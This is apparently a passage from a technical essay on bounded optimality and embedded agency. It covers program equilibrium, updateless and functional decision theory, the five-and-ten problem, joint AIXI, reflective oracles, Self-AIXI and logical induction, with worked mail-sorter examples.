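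A bounded-optimal program is best in environments that the designer has already described, while a program in equilibrium is best against another program that somebody else is choosing. From one player's side, that other program is part of the environment and reads the player's code, so the environment depends on the code in a way that Definition 6 leaves out.

Comparing texts also makes cooperation fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that if one player adds even a comment to the code, the other's copy will defect. Suppose the program has two versions, one with a comment and one without, and the opponent submits the one with the comment with probability $q$. A player earns 2 when the texts match and 1 when they don't, so submitting the version with the comment earns $1 + q$ on average and submitting the other earns $2 - q$.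 Which version is better therefore depends on $q$, even though they differ only in a comment that never runs.

Programs can avoid this by reasoning about what the other program does. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) uses provability logic to build agents that cooperate with opponents whose code differs from theirs, and that never cooperate with an opponent that defects. Duclaux and colleagues describe a version with limited resources called DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), which cooperates only if it finds a proof, of length at most $k$, that its opponent will cooperate with it. Earlier work by Critch and others showed that two DupocBots cooperate when $k$ is large enough, even though each needs a proof about the other. Their proof uses a version of Löb's theorem, which earlier stopped the sorter from trusting its successor.

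Programs rarely have full access to an opponent's code, so Duclaux and colleagues also study programs that receive only a probability distribution over what the opponent might be. In their Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, giving the programs more information increased how much cooperation an equilibrium could sustain.

### Does a swap reach the copies?

When a designer replaces a program, other things in the world may change with it. Suppose two mail sorters share a feeder, and each can either clear jams (cooperate) or leave them to the other (defect), with the payoffs above.

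- If the designer programs only one sorter and the other keeps its old program, which cooperates with probability $p$, cooperating is worth $2p$ and defecting $1 + 2p$.
- If the designer's program goes onto both sorters, cooperating is worth 2 and defecting 1.
- If the other sorter makes the same choice as the designer's with probability $r$, whichever program the designer installs, cooperating is worth $2r$ and defecting $3 - 2r$. Cooperating is better if $r$ is above 0.75.

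A designer who ships the software knows whether it goes onto one sorter or both, but $r$ is much harder to find out. A record showing that the two sorters agreed on 90% of past jams doesn't establish it, because the other sorter might have carried on as before if the designer had installed something else, in which case defecting is better. Demski and Garrabrant mention the idea that an agent controls its exact copies completely and that this control drops off sharply as the resemblance weakens, but they ask how this would work without answering.

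The ranking gives a definite order only after the designer has decided what changes along with the program.

### Putting the dependence into the agent

Two theories from outside academic philosophy try to have the agent work out this dependence itself. One is Wei Dai's *updateless decision theory*. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai (2009) describes the world as a large program that calls the agent's code $S$ as a subroutine. Choosing what $S$ returns for some input settles what it returns wherever the world calls it with that input. It also settles what any logically equivalent program returns for that input, including an accurate simulation inside a predictor.

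Dai's first example is a puzzle called counterfactual mugging. An agent has \$100, and a coin is tossed. On heads, a predictor asks for the \$100. On tails, she pays the agent \$10,000 if she predicts that it would have paid on heads. With a perfect predictor, an agent that would pay ends up with \$5,050 on average, and one that would refuse ends up with \$100. An agent that has already seen heads can only lose by paying. Dai's agent pays anyway, because it still counts the world where the coin landed tails and chooses by adding up the results across both worlds.

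In a later version of the theory, which McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out, the agent scores every possible mapping $f$ from inputs to outputs before it looks at its input:

$$EU(f) = \sum_{E} M(f, E)\,U(E)$$

Here $E$ is a possible history of the world, $U(E)$ is its utility, and $M(f, E)$ is the probability the agent gives to that history if it implements $f$. The agent finds the mapping with the highest score and returns the output that mapping assigns to the input it receives.

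The updateless formula is close to Definition 6. Both rank complete ways of behaving once, from a point of view before any percept arrives. But $M(f, E)$ can depend on $f$ in any way, including through a predictor's opinion of it, whereas Russell and Subramanian's programs affect the world only through their actions. The updateless formula also ignores how long anything takes to compute, and it requires the agent to do the maximising. Demski and Garrabrant object that the theory makes sense only if the agent's earlier self can foresee every situation, which a small agent in a large world can't do.

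One comment on Dai's post proposes a rule that brings the two ideas even closer. The agent should do what its creator would have written down for this input, given enough time to fill in a complete table. In the comment's example, two people each design an AI for a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and neither side can see the other's code. The comment argues that if the designers would defect themselves, they should also want their AIs to defect, and that an agent following the rule would do so.

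The other theory is *functional decision theory*. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) introduced it, and *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) presented it in a philosophy journal. An agent that follows it treats its decision as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results. Two working calculators give the same answer to 6288 + 1048 although neither affects the other. In the same way, an accurate model of the agent inside a predictor's head gives the same answer as the agent. The agent therefore compares a world where it takes one box and box B is probably full with a world where it takes both and box B is probably empty, and it takes one.

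If the function returns "one box", it is as impossible for it to return "two boxes" as for 6288 + 1048 to equal something other than 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has a satisfactory account of reasoning from impossible suppositions, and call this the main drawback of their theory compared with causal decision theory. They consider a way around it that looks a lot like ranking programs, in which the agent asks what would happen if it used a different decision function. That is an ordinary possibility, but they reject the approach because the predictor modelled the function the agent actually uses. To get the right answer, the agent would have to imagine every predictor responding as if the original function had behaved like the new one, which brings back the impossible supposition.

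The designer avoids this difficulty if the predictor reads the code after the designer installs it, because replacing the code then changes her prediction by ordinary cause and effect. The difficulty returns if she made her prediction before the designer installed the code, or if she based it on a copy elsewhere.

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory takes too much into account. He imagines a man who knows that having children would make him miserable, but who would rather live miserably than not exist. The man believes that his father followed functional decision theory and faced the same choice. If the theory recommended against having children, he would probably never have been born, so it recommends that he have them. A designer who swaps the program in one machine has no such reason, since the swap doesn't change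 what anyone's father decided.

### Five dollars or ten?

Impossible suppositions can cause trouble even when there is no predictor. In Demski and Garrabrant's *five-and-ten problem*, an agent that cares only about money can take a \$5 bill or a \$10 bill. Its program, $A$, has access to its own code and the code of its tiny universe, which pays out whatever $A$ takes. $A$ spends some time searching for proofs of statements of the form "if $A$ takes 5, the payoff is $x$, and if $A$ takes 10, the payoff is $y$". If it finds one in which $x$ is larger than $y$, it takes the \$5. Otherwise it takes the \$10.

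This seems harmless, but if $A$ searches for long enough, it takes the \$5. The argument goes as follows:

1. Let $P$ be the statement "if $A$ takes 5, the payoff is 5, and if $A$ takes 10, the payoff is 0".
2. Suppose that $P$ has a proof. $A$ finds it, sees that 5 is more than 0, and takes the \$5.
3. $P$ is then true. Its first half is true because $A$ takes 5 and gets 5. Its second half is true because $A$ doesn't take 10, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true.
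4. So a proof of $P$ would make $P$ true, and $A$'s proof system can establish this. By Löb's theorem, $P$ therefore has a proof.
5. $A$ finds that proof and takes the \$5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. Searching for the shortest proofs first helps in this universe because the legitimate proof is short. But if the universe does the same thing in a more complicated way, the legitimate proof gets longer while the spurious one barely grows.

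The designer has no trouble with this problem. The proof searcher scores 5 and a program that always takes the \$10 scores 10, so the designer installs the second. These scores come from running the universe twice, once with each program. $A$ can't do this because, like Emmy, it is inside the world it reasons about.

$A$ might instead learn what the other action leads to by occasionally taking it at random. Demski and Garrabrant show why this can mislead. An agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its code. The interviewer may not predict a single theft committed as a random experiment, so that theft may pay well. But a habit of stealing would be visible in the code, and the agent wouldn't get the job. The designer ranks a thieving program by what it earns when the interviewer can see that habit, which the experiment doesn't measure.

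### Best program or right act?

Schwarz's broader objection is that an engineer who asks which decision rule to build and an agent who asks what to do now are asking different questions. In one variant of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts the million in box B only if she expects the agent to take only box B when it sees both boxes full. A program that takes only box B if it is full, and both boxes otherwise, has an expected payoff of 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = \$990,010, compared with \$11,000 for a program that always takes both. But an agent that sees a full box B gets \$1,001,000 by taking both boxes and \$1,000,000 by taking only box B. Schwarz thinks that taking both is plainly rational, although he accepts that people who do so will seldom see the million.

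Yudkowsky and Soares reply that causal decision theorists would themselves commit in advance to taking one box if they could. They argue that if it is rational to make the commitment, it is rational to act as though one had made it. They also think it odd for a correct theory of choice to advise its followers to stop using it. Some causal decision theorists accept this consequence, and Schwarz doubts that either side can prove its case from premises the other would grant. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* suggests treating the one-boxer's reasons as something like cooperation with one's past self, without changing the theory of rational choice.

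Bounded optimality avoids the dispute because it scores whole programs rather than single acts. A program that starts with a one-boxing rule but switches to two-boxing when it sees the million is a two-boxer, and a predictor who reads the code will treat it as one.

The engineer's question is also difficult because some environments reward programs for reasons unrelated to how well they choose. Like the environment that gave no reward to one particular code, a world could punish every follower of functional decision theory, and Schwarz points out that an engineer would then be wise to build something else. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that somebody can do this to any theory, and that in a fair test the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour. They admit that they can't yet define fairness precisely. For example, if a game punishes anyone who acts as a particular agent would, the outcome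 depends only on behaviour, but that agent always loses. A designer can still find the program that scores best in such a game, whether or not the game is fair.

Schwarz also proposes building successful agents by changing what they care about. An agent that follows causal decision theory but cares about the other prisoner's sentence as much as its own will cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. One with enough pride will refuse to pay a blackmailer. In Russell and Subramanian's framework, such agents are also candidates, because the utility function in an agent's program doesn't have to match the designer's. In Newcomb's problem they would still take both boxes and earn \$11,000 on average, but Schwarz thinks such situations almost never arise in the real world.

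## Does the standard help an agent reason about a world that contains it?

A mail sorter has to predict its own computing to decide whether it has time for its slowest rule, and the prediction takes more computing. Every embedded agent has this difficulty, since its computing changes the world it is trying to predict. Orseau and Ring claim that ranking programs by value avoids the issue, because the best program may deal with self-reference or ignore it "to whatever extent is optimal for its environment".

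The deadline example supports the claim. Suppose each letter now shows its own deadline, 6 seconds for half of the letters and 8 seconds for the rest. As before, $r_2$ (quality 0.5) takes 5 seconds and $r_3$ (quality 0.7) takes 7.

| Program (made up) | Deadline of 6 s | Deadline of 8 s | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always runs $r_2$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always runs $r_3$ | 0 | 0.7 | 0.35 |
| Compares the deadline with a stored "7 seconds", which takes 0.5 s, then picks a rule | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
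| The same, but the comparison takes 1.5 s | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Simulates itself to see how long it will take | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last program never reaches a rule, because the simulated sorter also starts by simulating itself, and so on without end. The best program contains one fact about itself and spends half a second using it. If the comparison took 1.5 seconds or more, the sorter would do better to ignore the question and run $r_2$. The designer finds this out by comparing scores, without solving any puzzle about self-reference.

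### What the ranking leaves to the program

The designer in this example already knew that $r_3$ takes 7 seconds. A sorter that has to find this out may have the complete code of $r_3$ in its memory and still not know. The code and the chip together determine the running time, but running the rule may be the only way to learn it. Demski and Garrabrant use the term "logical uncertainty" for uncertainty about the consequences of what one already believes. An agent could know the true physics of its world and how the world began, and still work out only roughly what follows.

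Ordinary probability theory can't represent uncertainty about logical truths, because it assigns them all probability 1. Bayes' rule also requires the probability of each observation under each hypothesis. If the sorter can't work out what a hypothesis predicts, it doesn't know how to update that hypothesis's probability when a letter arrives. This problem has no perfect solution, because Gödel's theorem implies that no computable probability distribution agrees with every consequence of a rich enough logical theory. An agent's probabilities must therefore be either impossible to compute or inconsistent somewhere.

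A small program can get some guarantees about a world larger than itself. Suppose it keeps eight models of the mail, gives each an initial weight of 1/8, and shifts weight towards those that predict well. Its combined forecast gives whatever happens at least an eighth of the probability that the best of the eight models gave it. So the program's total logarithmic score over its whole life is at most 3 bits worse than that model's, even if all eight are wrong about the world. This guarantee covers only predictions. Demski and Garrabrant note that the existing optimality results for AIXI's actions require the true world to be among its hypotheses.

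A world that contains the program can also make the program's forecasts false. In one example, someone draws a map of a road that is still under construction, and the builders look at the map and deliberately build the road differently. No map of the finished road can then be accurate, however much the mapmaker knows.

The ranking handles all three difficulties in the same way. The best program's score already reflects whatever it does about unfinished calculations, missing hypotheses or forecasts that change the outcome. But the designer can't tell from this what such a program would look like.

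### The designer is in the world too

Orseau and Ring add that only the processes that define the initial program, such as its programmers, make genuine choices, because the environment computes everything the program does afterwards. Yet the programmers are also part of the environment, so the program ultimately results from the world's initial conditions. Orseau and Ring compare this to Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which explains a sequence by the programs that could have generated it.

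They don't discuss what this means for the designer's probabilities, but a made-up example shows the problem. An engineer must choose a small or a large program for a post office that is equally likely to be poor or rich, without knowing which it is. Poor offices have worse cameras, and they mostly hire engineers whose training inclines them to small programs. Engineers choose the small program 90% of the time in poor offices and 10% of the time in rich ones.

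| Program (made up) | Poor office | Rich office | Value with fixed probabilities | Value given that the engineer chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Large | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.475 | 0.535 |

The small program is better in both kinds of office, and Definition 6 selects it because $p(E)$ is the same for every program. In the last column, the engineer's choice counts as evidence about her employer. If she chooses the large program, she is probably in a rich office, so the large program's expected score goes up even though her choice doesn't affect the camera.

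Orseau and Ring's equation for the space-time-embedded agent uses probabilities of the second kind, since $\rho$ gives the probability of each later state given the starting program. They suggest that $\rho$ may be best understood as a very general distribution over possible worlds, adjusted using everything the designers know. If $\rho$ also covers how the designers came to write their program, the equation favours the large program. The designers can avoid this by treating the program as if it had been placed in the world from outside, as the writing machine $W$ does.

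A designer whose $\rho$ predicts her own choice with certainty has a worse problem. If she is sure to choose the small program, the large one has probability 0, and its value given that she chose it is undefined because calculating it means dividing 0 by 0. Demski and Garrabrant describe the same failure in an agent that knows its own next action. So ranking removes self-reference from the program only by leaving it with the designer. Neither Definition 6 nor Orseau and Ring's equation counts the time she spends ranking, even if she compares a million programs for a year while the mail piles up.

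### Joint AIXI

Other theories have the agent model itself. The most direct change to AIXI is to stop treating its own actions as inputs from outside. Wyeth and Hutter study this variant, which they call joint AIXI. It treats the whole record of actions and percepts, $a_1e_1a_2e_2\dots$, as one sequence and considers every program that could have generated it. Its probability for the next percept is

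$$\xi^U(e_t \mid h\,a_t) = \sum_i w_i(h\,a_t)\,\nu_i(e_t \mid h\,a_t)$$

where $h$ is the record so far, $\nu_i$ is a hypothesis about the whole sequence, and $w_i(h\,a_t)$ is the weight of that hypothesis once the agent has taken action $a_t$. In AIXI an action never changes the weights. In joint AIXI, hypotheses that predicted the action gain weight, just as the engineer's choice made a rich office more likely. Wyeth and Hutter identify this as a form of evidential decision theory, which rates an action by what one would expect to happen on learning that one had taken it.

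Joint AIXI can fail to learn a simple environment in which each action is 0 or 1 and the reward equals the action. Wyeth and Hutter show that for some infinite sequence of actions, the probability that joint AIXI's model assigns to the true record of echoes falls to 0. AIXI's own model assigns the true record at least some fixed positive probability on every sequence, because the echo is one of its hypotheses. The proof relies on an earlier theorem that, on such a sequence, joint AIXI's probability for the next echo falls below some fixed level less than 1 infinitely often. If that level is 0.9, a hundred such steps bring the probability of the whole record below $0.9^{100}$, or about 0.00003.

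The lost probability goes to the possibility that no further symbol appears, not to the wrong reward. Some of the programs in the model may stop producing output, so the probabilities of the next symbol can add up to less than 1. At one step the model might give 0.60 to the correct echo, 0.01 to the opposite, and 0.39 to no further symbol. Wyeth and Hutter also analyse a normalised version, which divides by the total, so that 0.60 becomes 0.60/0.61, or about 0.98. They prove that in every deterministic environment in AIXI's class, whatever the actions, this version's probability for the true next percept tends to 1. They think a similar result for environments that involve chance is unlikely, though the question is open.

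The negative result assumes that an adversary picks the actions. Wyeth and Hutter caution that joint AIXI picks its own actions and may never produce a sequence like the adversary's, so they don't know whether it behaves well in reasonable environments. The adversary's sequence has to be uncomputable, while the best policy in the echo environment, choosing 1 every time, is easy to compute. But joint AIXI's choices aren't drawn from its own hypotheses, so the usual learning theorems don't rule out bad behavior.

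### Oracles that answer questions about themselves

Agents that reason about each other run into the same regress as the self-simulating sorter. One agent runs the other's program to predict it, that program runs the first agent's, and neither finishes. In *Reflective Oracles* (2015), Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano found a way to stop the regress.

In computing theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can. Ordinarily, an oracle can't answer every question about machines that use it. Answering them all takes a stronger oracle, which has the same limit. A reflective oracle answers questions about machines that use that same oracle, of the form "does machine $T$, given input $x$, output the symbol $\alpha$ with probability above $p$?" It answers yes if the probability is above $p$ and no if it is below, and may answer at random if it is exactly $p$.

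Allowing random answers prevents contradictions. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a machine designed to contradict predictions of its own output. The machine requests a prediction of whether it will output $\alpha$ with probability above 1/2, then outputs $\beta$ if the answer is yes and $\alpha$ if it is no.

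1. If the oracle always says yes, the machine never outputs $\alpha$, so the answer is wrong.
2. If the oracle always says no, the machine always outputs $\alpha$, so the answer is wrong again.
3. If the oracle says yes 70% of the time, the machine outputs $\alpha$ with probability 0.3, so the oracle should always have said no.
4. If the oracle says yes exactly half the time, the machine outputs $\alpha$ with probability 1/2. This is the one case in which the oracle may answer at random, so its behaviour is consistent.

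A machine can find any such probability by repeated halving. It asks the oracle about 1/2, then about 1/4 or 3/4, and after ten questions it has narrowed the probability to an interval of width 1/1,024, apart from edge cases where the oracle answers by coin toss. The oracle also handles machines that may never finish. If a machine outputs $\alpha$ with probability 0.3 and $\beta$ with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever, the oracle answers as if the probability of $\alpha$ were some fixed number between 0.3 and 0.5. It thus divides the missing 0.2, which caused a problem for joint AIXI, between $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

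With a reflective oracle, an agent can be one of the things it reasons about. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) defines an AIXI-like mixture over every environment that a machine with the oracle can compute. The mixture gives any history at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the true environment gives it. The agent that plans with this mixture also runs on a machine with the oracle, so the mixture includes environments that contain such agents.

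This solves Kalai and Lehrer's 1993 problem of finding a rich set of strategies such that players who give every strategy in the set some probability will respond with strategies from the same set. Wyeth and colleagues prove that in any computable game there are strategies under which each player's behaviour becomes nearly the best response to the others, with probability approaching 1. The players don't need to know the game at the start, or even that other players exist. They use Thompson sampling, in which a player picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, acts as well as possible under that hypothesis for a while, and then picks again.

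Some reflective oracles are "limit-computable", meaning that an ordinary program can produce answers that eventually settle on the right ones, although nobody can tell when they have settled. Wyeth and colleagues think this makes the theory "at least distantly plausible" as a model of people, but they note that the theory depends critically on all players using the same oracle. Demski and Garrabrant object that the agents still have unlimited processing power and know every consequence of their beliefs. The agents can be uncertain about the world and each other, but not about the result of a calculation.

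### Predicting your own future choices

AIXI plans by assuming that it will act optimally at every later step. Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, is instead uncertain about its own policy. It has one mixture over environments and another over policies it might be following, and it updates the second by observing its own actions. At each step it takes the action with the highest value, assuming that it will afterwards behave as the second mixture predicts. Wyeth and colleagues compare this to human planning, since people make plans without knowing which strategy they will end up following.

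Suppose a sorter can open a tray of difficult letters. Opening the tray and finishing it earns 10, opening it and giving up earns 0, and leaving it shut earns 5. AIXI opens the tray because it assumes that it will finish. If Self-AIXI gives itself a 30% chance of finishing, opening the tray is worth 3, so it leaves the tray shut. At 60%, opening the tray is worth 6, so it opens it.

The pessimistic sorter is wrong about itself, because with the tray open it would see that finishing earns 10 and giving up earns 0. While the tray stays shut, it gets no direct evidence of its mistake. The original paper's results suggest that Self-AIXI's behaviour converges to AIXI's, but Wyeth and colleagues identify two gaps. First, the results hold only if the agent's actual policy is among those it considers, and the original paper gave no set of policies with this property. Reflective oracles provide one.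 Second, the results depend on a condition about how the agent behaves in situations that its own policy avoids, such as the sorter having the tray open. Wyeth and colleagues say that nobody has yet shown this condition to hold for any combination of policies and environments.

### Beliefs about universes

Self-AIXI treats its own policy and the environment as independent, so learning about itself doesn't change its beliefs about the environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (November 2025) combines the two in a single hypothesis called a universe, which assigns probabilities to both the agent's actions and its percepts. The agent gives each universe a weight and updates the weights on both actions and percepts. It evaluates each possible action by conditioning its expectations on taking that action, as joint AIXI does.

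The two sorters that share a feeder, with the same payoffs as before, illustrate the change. Suppose an agent running one of the sorters gives equal weight to two universes. Each sorter cooperates with probability 0.9 in one universe and 0.1 in the other.

| Agent (made up) | Chance that the other cooperates if the agent cooperates | Same, if the agent defects | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
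|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updates on percepts only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Updates on its own actions too | 0.82 | 0.18 | 1.64 | 1.36 |

Cooperating raises the weight the second agent gives the cooperative universe to 0.9, so it expects the other sorter to cooperate with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The first agent defects and the second cooperates, although both started with the same beliefs. In the earlier discussion of these two sorters, a designer had to supply the probability $r$ that the other sorter would make the same choice, but here the agent estimates it.

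The paper argues that some belief in similarity follows naturally from a prior that favours universes with short descriptions. Under such a prior, a universe with two copies of a program has an advantage over one with two unrelated programs, because its description needs to include the program's code only once. The paper proves that under this kind of prior, the agent's policy always carries some information about the rest of the universe.

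Its central convergence theorem is that an agent's predictions of both its own actions and its percepts converge to the truth with probability 1 if the agent's mixture gives the true universe some weight. In games, such agents come to play what the paper calls subjective embedded equilibria, in which each agent does nearly as well as possible by its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the others are to it. Under further conditions, they approach an equilibrium in which the beliefs about similarity are correct. Two copies of the same agent can then cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, which the usual equilibrium concept for a single round rules out. The paper presents these agents as an idealised model of current AI systems built on foundation models, which also predict actions and observations in one stream.

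The theorem requires the agent to belong to its own set of hypotheses. The paper shows that reflective oracles can provide this. It also constructs an alternative, the reflective universal inductor, which predicts sequences produced by programs that use the inductor itself. The paper avoids the engineer's division by zero by requiring the mixture to give every possible history a positive probability, including histories with actions the agent would never take.

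The paper also points out that which universe is true can depend on the agent's prior. The environment that AIXI faces is the same whatever AIXI believes at the start, but a true universe contains the agent and its beliefs. If the designer changes the agent's initial weights, the agent may act differently, and then a different universe is the true one. So the designer can't first work out which universe is true and then give the agent a prior that fits it.

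### Limited computation and self-reference together

None of these agents could run on the mail sorter's chip, so none is in $\mathcal{L}_M$. They weigh infinitely many hypotheses, and most of them plan with unlimited time. A designer could still rank finite imitations of them, such as a program that stores fifty universes and plans one letter ahead. But the convergence theorems would not apply unless one of the fifty gave enough probability to what actually happens, and the program would lose letters while it updated its weights. The ranking would show whether this self-knowledge was worth the time, as it did for the stored "7 seconds", but not which fifty universes to keep.

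Matching pennies shows how the two approaches can reach the same answer for different reasons. Suppose each player simulates the other to some depth, and the first wins if the pennies match. If the first player expects heads, it chooses heads. A second player that foresees this chooses tails, a first player that foresees that also chooses tails, and so on in a cycle. Whoever looks exactly one step further than the other wins. With a reflective oracle, the agents never have to stop at an arbitrary depth, and players who consider only the present round end up tossing a coin. A designer with a finite chip could reason that an opponent is as likely to look one step further as one step less, so simulation wins half the time, as a coin toss would, but takes longer. Tossing a coin is then the better program. But if the designer knows that most opponents stop after one step, a program that takes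 two steps is better.

Logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, comes closer to treating both problems in one theory. It starts from the classical test of rational belief, that an agent should never be willing to accept a set of bets that is certain to lose it money. Suppose a sorter gives probability 0.6 to both "$r_3$ will finish in time" and "$r_3$ will not finish in time". Someone can sell it a bet on each for 0.60, where a winning bet pays 1. The sorter pays 1.20 and gets back 1, whatever $r_3$ does.

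An agent with limited computing can't pass this test in full. If it gives probability 0.5 to the claim that some 200-digit number is prime, anyone who has worked out the answer can take its money. According to Demski and Garrabrant, one idea behind logical induction is to count only bets that someone could find by quick calculation. The sorter's two bets fail this weaker test, because adding 0.6 and 0.6 is easy. The belief about the large number can pass as long as nobody can quickly compute the answer. An agent can therefore assign reasonable probabilities to the results of calculations it hasn't finished, including calculations about itself. Demski and Garrabrant call logical induction an early attempt at an analogue of Solomonoff's theory that includes mathematical uncertainty.

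The computing limit in this test applies to whoever offers the bets, not to the agent's own computing on a particular machine, and the test doesn't account for the consequences of a late answer. A sorter could pass by assigning a sensible probability to $r_3$ finishing in 8 seconds, even if calculating that probability took so long that no rule could then finish before the deadline.
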